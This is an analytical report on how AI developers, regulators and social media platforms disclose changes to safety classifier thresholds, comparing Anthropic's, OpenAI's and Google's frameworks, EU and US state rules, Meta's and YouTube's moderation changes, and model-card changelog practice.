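Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, the availability of similar models is one of several factors Google considers when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. In describing this factor, Google does not promise, as OpenAI does, to acknowledge publicly when it has relied on it.

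Google's rule on when to reassess a model does not fit recalibrations well either. After a model's first release, Google conducts another full capability assessment of a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes this could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Loosening a classifier might well undermine those reasons, because they include how effective the safeguards are. But it doesn't make the model more capable, so it doesn't meet the first condition.

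Google has described other reviews that could catch such a change. When it introduced version 2.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) said that it continues to review and update both its safeguards and the "safety case" after deployment. A safety case is an argument that the company has reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body has to approve it before general release. A conscientious reviewer would want the safety case to reflect a loosened safeguard, but updating it does not by itself inform the public. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the current version, concludes that the framework has improved but still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

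If a comparison with other developers plays a major part in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk and relies partly on such a comparison, the report must also discuss how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what part this played in the decision. These rules apply to Risk Reports, so they do not require Anthropic to get the board's approval before it loosens a classifier between two reports.

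### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks," which include help with weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks. Companies can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

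The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires a signatory to write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before putting a model on the market. Under Measure 7.2, the report must explain in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. Measure 7.6 requires the signatory to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. Such grounds include a listed condition coming about, a material change in the model's capabilities or in how people use it, and a serious incident or near miss.

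Whether a recalibration triggers an update can therefore depend on what the company wrote at launch. The invented company in the worked example loosened its classifier and saw its miss rate rise from 1% to 3%. If the company wrote in its Model Report that the safety argument fails when the miss rate exceeds 2%, it has to update the report. If it referred only to "effective classifiers," it could argue that its classifier is still effective. The AI Office could remove much of this uncertainty by pressing companies to state the conditions in measurable terms.

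The discovery that prompts a company to tighten a safeguard might undermine its safety argument, though the tightening itself is unlikely to. If someone finds a jailbreak that defeats a safeguard, the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable may no longer hold, even before it starts work on a new classifier. If Anthropic was right that the Amazon technique stayed within the safety margin, its original argument probably still held. An official who disagreed could call the bypass a near miss and ask for an updated report.

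The Code is stricter about timing when the company itself makes the change. If a deliberate change to a model triggers an update, the signatory must finish the update, and the full risk assessment behind it, before putting the change on the market. This would prevent a company from loosening a safeguard before assessing the consequences, but it is uncertain whether changing a classifier counts as changing "a model." Technically it does not, because the classifier is a separate system and the main model is unchanged. Yet the Code lists filters on a model's inputs and outputs among the safeguards that can make its risks acceptable. If the timing rule did not cover these filters, a company might have to reassess a model before giving it a new tool, but could switch off its biology filter and reassess it afterwards. The broader reading, which includes filters, serves the rule's purpose better,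 though a company could defend the narrower one from the wording.

The public would see little of this process. Under Measure 7.7, a signatory gives the AI Office an updated report within five business days of confirming it, normally without redactions. Measure 10.2 requires a public summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company can omit anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

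Measure 10.1 probably applies to the widest range of recalibrations. It requires signatories to keep an up-to-date, detailed description of their safeguards and to give it to the AI Office on request. The duty applies whether or not a change makes the model riskier, so it covers tightening as well as loosening. The measure does not specify how detailed the description must be, so a company might record a new classifier but not a small adjustment to its cutoff. Keeping a dated log of every change would be safer, and officials investigating an incident could use it to work out which version was running at the time.

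Signatories must also maintain a framework describing their general approach to systemic risks. According to *Silent Revision* (2026), by Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, they must assess the framework at least every twelve months, attach a changelog to each update explaining how and why the framework changed, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. A recalibration would trigger these rules only if it required a change to the framework, for example because the text specified a maximum miss rate.

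These obligations have applied since August 2, 2025, but under the AI Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. The July tightening came a month before that second date and the August loosening five days after it. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because companies can send their Model Reports to the AI Office confidentially, the public may never learn whether a particular recalibration led to an updated report.

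### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Companies that don't keep the commitments in their frameworks face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case.

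Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. This distinction affects both Fable 5 changes. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, which the voluntary policy's thresholds omit. The promise to keep biology classifiers at least as robust as the first ones is in the voluntary policy, so breaking it would not automatically break the law.

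SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Zhu points out that the law does not define "material modification". Most recalibrations don't modify the framework, so the missing definition hardly matters for them. For example, a company whose framework commits it to running biology classifiers can move their cutoff without changing the text. Only a framework that includes specific settings or error rates would need new wording.

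Anthropic's practice is consistent with this reading. In its compliance framework, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. Version 2 is dated July 24, about three weeks after the cyber tightening. According to the changelog that Zhu reproduces, that version revised a threshold for automated research and made minor corrections to terminology. The changelog has no entry on classifiers, and Zhu's September paper lists no later version. Anthropic has also withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the framework, so readers can't check the entries against the old texts.

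SB 53 also requires a transparency report, which can be a system card, when a company deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers have to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. Again, a separate classifier is probably not part of the model, so whether a company has to report could depend on how it makes a change. If it retrains the model to answer more biology questions, it has modified the model, perhaps substantially. If it gets the same result for users by loosening a classifier, it probably has not. The law leaves companies to describe in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial, so a company could choose to count major changes to safeguards. Anthropic has proposed a similar federal requirement that companies update system cards when they substantially modify their models, and that wording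 has the same gap.

This may help explain why Anthropic published better evidence in September than in July or August. The September changes to the cyber safeguards came with a new model, Fable 5.1, and therefore with a system card. The earlier changes applied to a model already on the market.

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements is the provision most likely to affect how a company talks about a recalibration. It covers what a company says about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, and whether it follows its framework. It exempts statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. A company that did not announce a change would not be making a statement. But if it announced 85% fewer blocks and left out evidence that misses had tripled, the attorney general could argue that the announcement was misleading even though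 the figure was correct. It is less clear how the ban applies to older documents, such as a system card that was accurate at launch but became wrong after the company loosened a safeguard. The company could reply that a dated document describes only the past, which is more convincing if the document carries a note that the safeguards have since changed.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk limits all these duties. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon easily fits the definition. For cyberattacks, the definition refers to a model acting without meaningful human oversight. Much of what Fable 5's cyber classifier blocks is help for a human attacker, so the law may barely apply to the July change.

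New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The act probably won't settle whether changing a separate classifier counts as modifying a model.

### How the rules apply to the two Fable 5 changes

Anthropic announced both changes publicly. The table shows what each set of rules required it to do. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks don't bind Anthropic, so their rows show what it would have had to do if they did.

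| Rule | July 1: cyber classifier tightened | August 7: biology classifier loosened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Unclear: Risk Reports don't have to cover cyber threats | Report in a Risk Report if "noteworthy"; no immediate notice |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No public notice | No public notice, unless the reason was a rival's release |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | No new capability assessment | No new capability assessment; unclear whether the safety case needs an update |
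| EU Code: update the Model Report | Unclear: depends on whether the bypass undermined the safety argument | Unclear: depends on whether the change did, and on the conditions listed at launch |
| EU Code: keep records of safeguards | Yes, though the level of detail is unclear | Yes, though the level of detail is unclear |
| SB 53: publish a modified framework | Probably not | Probably not |
| SB 53: publish a transparency report | Probably not, since the model stayed the same | Probably not, since the model stayed the same |
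| SB 53: avoid misleading statements | Unclear: much cyber misuse may fall outside the law | Yes, for the announcement; unclear for older documents |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in effect | Not yet in effect |

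## How social media platforms have reported changes to moderation thresholds

Social media companies also use classifiers to score content and act on anything that scores above a cutoff, and they have changed those cutoffs for years. The closest precedent is Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. It tightened its classifiers during a crisis in 2023 and told the public about only some of the changes. In 2025 it loosened them, and its chief executive announced the change in a video.

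### Meta's emergency tightening in 2023

Violent and graphic posts surged on Meta's platforms after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023 and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza. Meta lowered the confidence threshold at which its classifiers removed posts from Israel and Gaza, in any language. The change covered its rules on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. Meta accepted that it would wrongly remove more posts in order to miss fewer violations while it might be short of human reviewers. It called the change temporary but had not restored the old thresholds by December 11.

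These details come from two rulings the Oversight Board published that December, *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023) and *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* (2023). The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions on individual posts and can overrule them.

On October 13, Meta disclosed that it would lower the threshold at which its systems stop recommending doubtful posts, according to Axios' *Social media firms scramble to curb wartime misinformation* (2023). This was a milder step than removing more posts, because posts that Meta stops recommending stay up but reach fewer people.

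Journalists uncovered another change through internal documents. In the Wall Street Journal article *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments*, Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell (2023) reported that Meta normally hid an Instagram comment as hateful only when its system was 80% certain that the comment broke the rules. Meta lowered this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, then to 25% for the Palestinian territories. US Senator Elizabeth Warren repeated these figures in a letter to Meta that December. The figures apply to hiding comments, and the Board's rulings give none for removing posts.

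If the system's percentages were accurate, one in five comments scoring exactly at the 80% cutoff was harmless. At a 40% cutoff, three in five such comments would be harmless, and at 25%, three in four. Errors would be less common across all hidden comments, since many score far above the cutoff. But the percentages may not have been accurate, since Meta's automatic systems had trouble with both Hebrew and the Palestinian dialect of Arabic, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*.

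Meta had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world, and some Muslim employees objected that the 25% cutoff broke that promise. A spokesperson replied that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so Meta needed a lower threshold there to get the same results as elsewhere. To the employees, equal treatment meant the same cutoff for everyone, while Meta was aiming for similar levels of visible abuse in each region. Meta's approach made a harmless comment more likely to disappear if its author was Palestinian. Users could hardly argue about that choice before the documents leaked, because they didn't know about it.

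### What the Oversight Board found and what Meta did

The Al-Shifa case concerned an Instagram video showing dead and injured people, including children, after a strike at or near a hospital in Gaza City. Meta's automated systems removed it for graphic violence. They also rejected the user's appeal because the classifier's confidence level was high. Meta concluded only after the Board chose the case that it should have left the video up behind a warning screen.

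The Board found that too little human oversight had led to the mistake, and that the lowered threshold "may have" made matters worse. The Board was right to be cautious, because if the classifier gave the video a high score, it might well have removed it under the old cutoff too. The lowered threshold probably played no part in the hostages case, where Meta removed a video of a woman's abduction because it matched a copy in a bank of forbidden videos. So the Board did not show in either ruling that Meta removed a post because of the new cutoff. To show that, it would have needed the post's score and both cutoffs.

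The Board repeated earlier requests that Meta tell users when an automated system has acted against them and publish the number of automated removals under each rule, along with the share that human reviewers later reverse. The Board considered this data especially important when a company has lowered its thresholds, but it did not ask Meta to publish the thresholds themselves.

The Board also criticized Meta for changing its rules without telling users. Meta began allowing some hostage videos around October 20, at first only from accounts on a special list, then from all accounts on November 16. It didn't announce the change until December 5. The Board had previously asked Meta to announce such temporary exceptions, their duration and their expiry. That request concerned written rules, but it applies equally to temporary thresholds.

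Meta had already restored both posts by the time the Board ruled. Meta's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023) says that the Board made no new recommendations and that the company would therefore post no further updates on the case. Meta then had no deadline for restoring the old thresholds or announcing that it had.

A year later, the BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* described leaked messages in which an engineer warned that the change to Instagram comments might introduce a new bias against Palestinian users. Meta confirmed the change and defended it as a response to a "spike in hateful content". It said it had since reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war, but did not say when.

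Outsiders who tried to measure the effects could not separate those of the threshold change from other causes. Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) documented more than 1,000 cases of removed or suppressed content, but a collection of complaints doesn't show how common the problem was or which system caused it. The BBC compared engagement on Facebook pages in the year before and the year after the attack. It fell 77% for 20 Palestinian news organizations, rose 37% for 20 Israeli ones and roughly doubled for 30 Arabic-language outlets based elsewhere. The growth at those other Arabic-language outlets makes a general loss of interest in Arabic news an unlikely explanation for the Palestinian decline. But engagement depends heavily on recommendations, so the figures are weak evidence about removals or hidden comments.

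### Meta's loosening in 2025

In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) announced on January 7, 2025 that Meta would require "much higher confidence" before its filters took content down. He called this a tradeoff and acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" in return for removing fewer innocent people's posts. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement about Fable 5's biology safeguard gave far more technical detail but made no comparable acknowledgment about misses.

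Zuckerberg gave no figures, and he announced several other changes at the same time. Meta would narrow the scope of its rules by dropping restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender. It would also stop scanning automatically for less serious violations and wait for users to report them. Anyone who later saw more harmful content on Facebook could not tell how much of it came from the higher cutoffs.

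Meta's later reports include figures for both kinds of error. For misses, Meta estimates prevalence, the percentage of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. For false positives, it first reported the fall in mistakes in the United States and later switched to a global figure called precision. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines this as the share of removals that were correct, which Meta estimates by having people check a sample of removed content.

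The table draws on Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

| Quarter | Mistaken removals | Prevalence of graphic violence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | Perhaps 1 to 2 in every 10 actions in December | 0.06–0.07% | |
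| Q1 2025 | US mistakes cut in half | About 0.09% | People shared more of it; work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | US mistakes down over 75% | Rose; no figure in the summary | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | Precision over 90% on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
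| Q2 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The prevalence of graphic violence on Facebook roughly tripled in a year and a half. The loosening clearly contributed, since Meta blamed it for the increase in the second quarter of 2025. We can't tell how much it contributed, because Meta changed how people labelled the samples in the following quarter, so content that would not have counted as a violation in June might have counted in September. Meta could have solved this by having people label one old sample under both procedures and publishing the two results. The same problem may return, because Meta announced in March 2026 that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence.

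Relaxed rules can distort the prevalence figure in the opposite direction. SMEX, a digital rights organization based in Beirut, pointed out that prevalence counts only violations of Meta's current rules. When Meta permits something it used to forbid, prevalence falls even if people see as much of it as before. A small reported rise could therefore have been larger under the old rules.

A company can make far fewer moderation mistakes mainly because it removes less content. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, and after loosening its classifier removes 300, 37 of them wrongly. Mistakes have fallen by 75%, but precision, the share of removals that were correct, has only risen from 85% to about 88%. Something like this may have happened at Meta, which reported removing less content across a range of policies in early 2025. US mistakes and global precision aren't directly comparable,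 so the published figures aren't enough to tell whether it did.

Precision is the share of removals that were correct, while the false positive rate used for AI safeguards divides mistakes by all harmless content. In the third quarter of 2025, about one in ten of Meta's removals was wrong, but Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. A company could quote either number for the same mistakes, and most readers would find the second much more reassuring.

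Because Meta published figures on both enforcement mistakes and harmful content, journalists could challenge its presentation of them. Meta opened its first report after the change by announcing that it had halved mistakes. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* led with the increase in harmful content from the same report.

The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* (2025) mainly criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily, outside its regular procedure, and without saying publicly whether it had first assessed their effects on human rights. The Board asked Meta to examine whether relying less on automated detection would affect some countries more than others, especially those in conflict. A cutoff that works well enough in a peaceful country could let through incitement during a riot.

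In the same set of decisions, the Board found that Meta had been too slow to activate emergency measures during the 2024 riots in the United Kingdom. It asked Meta to set fixed criteria that would trigger such measures immediately, and to publish the procedures. In its *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024), last updated in June 2025, Meta promised only to assess whether this was feasible.

### YouTube in 2020 and 2025

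In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic and let its automated systems remove more videos without human review. It announced the change at the time and warned that it would remove some videos that broke no rules. It also promised not to penalize accounts for videos removed without human review unless it was highly confident of a violation. That August, it explained that it had deliberately accepted lower accuracy in sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety.

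YouTube's regular enforcement reports show the effect:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about 6.1 million | about 11.4 million |
| Appeals | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Videos restored after appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | about 25% | about 50% |

The last row is the best evidence that accuracy fell. An increase in bad videos would explain more removals, but it wouldn't obviously explain why the share of successful appeals doubled. The appeals don't give the overall error rate, though. YouTube restored 1.4% of the videos it removed in the second quarter, which is a minimum estimate of the error rate because fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. We also can't assume that half of all removals were wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. YouTube brought back more human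 review later that year.

YouTube made a change in the other direction without announcing it. In June 2025 the New York Times reported that the company had told its moderators the previous December to leave up more videos that might be in the public interest, on subjects such as elections, immigration and gender. Such a video could now stay up if no more than half of it broke the rules, up from a quarter. People, rather than a classifier, applied this threshold, but it worked in a similar way. YouTube responded that it regularly updates its guidance on such exceptions.

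YouTube's published figures didn't show the change. In the first quarter of 2025, it removed about 193,000 videos for hateful or abusive content, 22% more than a year earlier. A reader who saw only the number of removals would have guessed that YouTube had become stricter.

### What the Digital Services Act adds

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish regular reports on content moderation. Under Article 15, a platform that uses automated moderation must describe the systems and their purposes, give indicators of their accuracy and possible error rate, and explain the safeguards it applies. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language.

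Early reports were hard to compare because each company chose its own format, so the European Commission introduced a standard template. The largest platforms' first reports using it covered the second half of 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026. The template has sections for orders from governments, notices from users, restrictions the platform imposed on its own initiative, complaints and reversals, automated systems, and human moderators. It sorts restrictions by type of content and counts the violations that automated systems detected. A separate written section explains how the automated systems work and how the platform measures their accuracy.

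Platforms have no field for reporting a threshold or the date it changed. They also have some freedom in how they measure accuracy. A platform could count a decision as wrong only if a user appealed and won, but then making appeals harder would improve its figures. Checking a random sample of removals, as Meta does to measure precision, would also find mistakes that nobody appealed.

The Act also requires a platform that removes or restricts a post to give the affected user its reasons, including whether it used automation. The platform sends a copy, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission runs. Researchers can use these records to count automated removals by day, instead of waiting for a six-month total.

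### Could a reader detect a threshold change?

A reader who has figures for removals, precision and prevalence for the same content can sometimes work out what happened. The table shows how each event would usually affect them if nothing else changed.

| Event | Removals | Precision | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company lowers the cutoff (tightening) | Up | Down | Down |
| Company raises the cutoff (loosening) | Down | Up | Up |
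| People post more violating content | Up | Up | Up |
| Company improves the classifier | Either | Up | Down |
| Reviewers count more content as violating | No change | Up | Up |

Meta's first report of 2025 fits the second row. Removals fell across a range of policies, as did mistakes, and the prevalence of graphic violence rose. A careful reader might have suspected a loosening even without Zuckerberg's announcement. But Meta had also switched off some automated systems and begun requiring several layers of review for some removals, and either step would produce the same pattern. The reader would have known that Meta had become more lenient, but not that it had moved a cutoff or how far.

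The 2023 tightening would have been much harder to spot. Meta lowered its cutoffs just as people began posting more violent content. Both changes would have increased removals, but they would have had opposite effects on precision and on prevalence. Meta's global figures would have changed little in any case, because Israel and Gaza together have about 12 million people, roughly 0.4% of the number who use Facebook each month. If they had accounted for 0.4% of removals and removals there had tripled, removals worldwide would have risen by only 0.8%.

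The standard EU reports would not have helped much with that case either. Neither Arabic nor Hebrew is an official EU language, so the required breakdown of accuracy would have left out the two languages that mattered most. On the current timetable, a platform that changed a cutoff on October 7 would also have until the end of February to publish the figures for that period.

A short-lived change may not show up even in quarterly figures. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what Meta called a very brief period, but its overall rate of mistakes stayed about the same. The public knows about the bug because Meta chose to mention it. Outsiders have a better chance of spotting such a change in the Commission's database, where a sudden jump in automated removals under one rule on one day would stand out. They would still have to ask the platform whether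 it had changed a cutoff, retrained a classifier or fixed a fault.

### What carries over to AI safeguards

AI companies could easily copy several of these practices. YouTube in 2020 and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg in 2025 warned users which kind of error would become more common, and neither company had to reveal how its classifiers worked. An AI company can give the same kind of warning when it loosens a biology classifier. If it tightens a safeguard in an emergency, it can set a date for reviewing the change and announce when the change ends, which Meta failed to do after 2023.

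Meta's experience with prevalence shows that reported figures are hard to compare when the definition behind them changes. Anthropic's two meanings of "false positive" for Fable 5 cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Publishing the old and new measures side by side for one period would solve it there too.

Averages also hide effects on small groups of AI users. Security researchers or virologists may make up as small a share of a chatbot's users as people in Israel and Gaza do of Facebook's, so a change that makes the product useless for them may barely affect the overall block rate. Publishing block rates by type of work would show these effects.

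Other parts of the platform model depend on conditions that AI companies don't have. A removed post still exists and its author knows what the platform took down, so the author can appeal, a reviewer can restore the post, and the platform can count how often this happens. Someone whose question a chatbot blocks will usually rephrase it, go elsewhere or give up. Even if the company offers an appeal, an answer that arrives two days later may be of no use. An AI company would therefore learn less about its false positives from successful appeals than YouTube did, and would have to rely on sampling blocked requests, much as Meta samples removals.

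Social media platforms and AI companies differ more in how easily they can find misses. Other users can see harmful posts and report them, and such posts are common enough for a platform to find by random sampling. At a prevalence of 0.07%, a sample of 100,000 views contains about 70 views of violating content. In the worked example of the AI company that loosened its classifier, a sample of 100,000 requests would have about a 3% chance of containing even one of the three misses, and no bystander would see the model's answer and report it.

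After Meta loosened its detection of graphic violence, it could see prevalence rising in its next report and adjust a few months later. An AI company can't do this with a safeguard against catastrophic misuse, because it might learn that it had helped with a biological weapon only after someone had used the weapon. It therefore needs evidence on misses before it loosens the safeguard. Sampling would work better for more common and less severe misuse, such as simple scams or crude malware, so the platforms' methods would be more useful there.

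## How model cards, changelogs and safety policies are updated in practice

AI companies describe their safeguards mostly in system cards, which they write when they launch a model. The system card grew out of the model card, a one- to two-page record that researchers, most of them at Google, proposed for machine learning models in general.

### The original proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, recommends that a model card state which version of the model it covers and how that version differs from earlier ones. Readers can then check whether they have the latest version and match known bugs to the right one. If a model turns scores into decisions, the card should also give the threshold and the reasons for choosing it. A digital card should ideally have a slider that shows how the model performs at other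 thresholds. For classifiers, the paper recommends publishing four error rates, including the false positive rate and the miss rate, and explaining which of them the developer prioritized.

One of the two sample cards in Mitchell and colleagues' paper covers a classifier that scores how toxic a comment is, which is close to what a safeguard classifier does. The card shows that version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian," and that version 5 treated such terms more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card with each new release. However, this sample card would not reveal a change of cutoff, because its measure of accuracy doesn't depend on the cutoff. Shire and Kim's probes showed the danger of relying on such a measure.

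Applied literally, the proposal would call for a separate card for every safeguard classifier, listing its version number, cutoff and both error rates, and an updated card whenever the classifier is retrained. In practice, companies write the card for the main model and describe the classifiers there. If a company retrains only a classifier, no new model release prompts it to revise the card. The proposal also allowed companies to withhold sensitive details and warned that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who write it.

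### Amending a published card

A company can update a published system card in several ways. It can issue an addendum, as OpenAI did in October 2025 with new results on how GPT-5 handled sensitive conversations. It can put a correction in a later card, as xAI did in its card for Grok 4.1 (Abraham and Bucknall, *Silent Updates*, 2026). In both cases, someone who reads only the original card may never learn of the change. Replacing the file solves that problem but removes the old text, so readers have to rely on a changelog to see what changed.

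When Anthropic updates a model card, it replaces the file and puts a dated changelog at the front. In the 16 days after Fable 5's launch, it added two entries to the model's card. The first, on June 11, covered Anthropic's switch from a hidden restriction on AI research to a visible fallback. In the changelog, Anthropic listed the sections it had rewritten and even noted that it had removed the word "further" from one of them.

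The changelog entry links to a post on X but gives no reason for the change. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time, while a hidden one can target requests more narrowly. Anthropic also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers, but the changelog doesn't mention this. Readers must also look elsewhere for the original description, for example in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), which quoted the passage from the 319-page card a day after launch.

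The second entry, on June 25, documented a smaller change better. Anthropic (2026) had called the risk from misalignment "low" in the executive summary of a June 22 copy of the card. The changelog gives the old wording, the new wording ("very low") and the reason for the change, which was to match a later section.

By contrast, Anthropic had not added the July 1 cyber classifier to the card's changelog three weeks after the classifier went live. On July 22, the changelog still ended with the June 25 entry. Unless Anthropic had rewritten the cyber section without logging it, the card's results from attacks on the cyber safeguards, including tests by the UK AI Security Institute, came from a classifier that the company no longer used. Anthropic did publish some evidence about the new classifier in a blog post, which reported that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and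 Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. Anthropic also announced the August 7 biology change in a blog post, but the July 22 copy of the card is too early to show whether the company later recorded that change in the card.

Careful wording can keep a card accurate for longer. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic wrote that flagged requests in its apps go to the most recent Claude Opus model, and named Opus 4.8 only as the model at the time of release. That description stayed correct when Opus 5 became the fallback for biology. Test results are harder to word so that they stay accurate after a classifier changes.

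The September card for Fable 5.1 gave readers an up-to-date description again, but Anthropic compared the new cyber safeguards only with Fable 5's "at launch" in June, not with the July classifier. This omission matters little for false positives, because the July classifier produced more of them than the launch version, so an improvement on launch is probably an even bigger improvement on July. It could matter a great deal for missed attacks, because the September safeguards could let through more attacks than July's and still do better than June's.

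Readers still need a changelog even if they can compare two copies of a model card by machine. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated service that tracks changes to companies' documents, found 251 sentence-level differences between the July 8 and July 14 copies of the Claude Sonnet 5 card. Many were changes to spacing, punctuation and page numbers. The new changelog pointed to one update, which ConductAtlas identified as a change to the section on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Readers need the changelog to find that update without checking all 251 differences, and the comparison to check whether the other differences were trivial.

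Anthropic also summarizes each model's safeguards in its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). It condenses these summaries from its longer technical assessments, so any gaps in the assessments are likely to appear in the summaries too.

### Matching a system to its evaluation

Release notes could in principle report the changes that system cards leave out. Abraham and Bucknall examined how well they do so, along with other ways companies track versions. They looked for silent updates, changes to a deployed system that affect users and that the company does not publicly tie to a named version and date. An unannounced change to a classifier counts, even if the model stays the same.

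The study scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on 29 questions. The average was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44%. OpenAI had the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). The counts for individual practices are more informative:

| Practice | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Keeps public release notes or a changelog | 8 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
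| Compares safety results across versions | 6 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders match the system they use to a published evaluation | 0 |
| Ties its usage policy to a model version | 0 |

The total score is a poor measure of how openly a company reports changes to its safeguards. Only one of the 29 questions is about whether a changelog covers changes to refusals, safety filters or content policy. Six are about retiring old models, and three of those are worth up to three points each. A company could therefore raise its score considerably by giving long notice before withdrawing a model, without disclosing anything about its classifiers.

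Most AI companies publish detailed safety results, but none lets outsiders match a system to its evaluation. In its forty-page GPT-5 card, for example, OpenAI reports scores for variants named gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Developers can request dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI did not specify in the card which dated version it had tested. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used an even less specific name, deepseek-chat, for ten documented releases over nineteen months.

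Anthropic came closest to meeting the standard. It gives recent models fixed identifiers, and it stated in the card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had evaluated the final released version. Outsiders still have to trust that the system answering their requests has the same model, instructions and classifiers as the one Anthropic tested. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, shows that a firmer link between tested and deployed versions is technically possible. It labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so a tester who records the code can later confirm that the version is identical.

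A model name doesn't identify the safeguards in place, because a company can change the classifiers without renaming the model. Fable 5 kept its name through the July and August changes, so two researchers who tested it on biology questions, one in June and one in late August, could have found very different block rates. A public version number for the classifier would have shown whether Anthropic updated it between the two tries of "What is protein?" Without one, it is debatable whether the August change was a silent update under Abraham and Bucknall's definition, since Anthropic gave a date and named the model but did not identify the classifier version.

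One person did all the scoring for the study. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies again, so there is no measure of how closely two raters would agree. The question about flagging safety-relevant changes required only a yes or no, so the two companies that flag them may not flag all of them. The count may also miss some disclosures, because the question is about changelogs and Anthropic announced its July and August changes in blog posts. The researchers also consulted many of their sources in May 2026, before Fable 5 came out.

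The zeros are more reliable than the overall scores. Whenever all nine companies scored zero on a question, the researchers searched documentation and archived pages for a counterexample. But they could see only public evidence, so companies that scored zero may still keep such records internally. The researchers propose a set of triggers for disclosure, one of which would cover every change to a classifier.

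### How companies report changes to their safety policies

Safety frameworks are a better test of how fully companies describe their own changes, because anyone with the old and new versions can compare them. Zhu did this for twelve revisions by seven companies.

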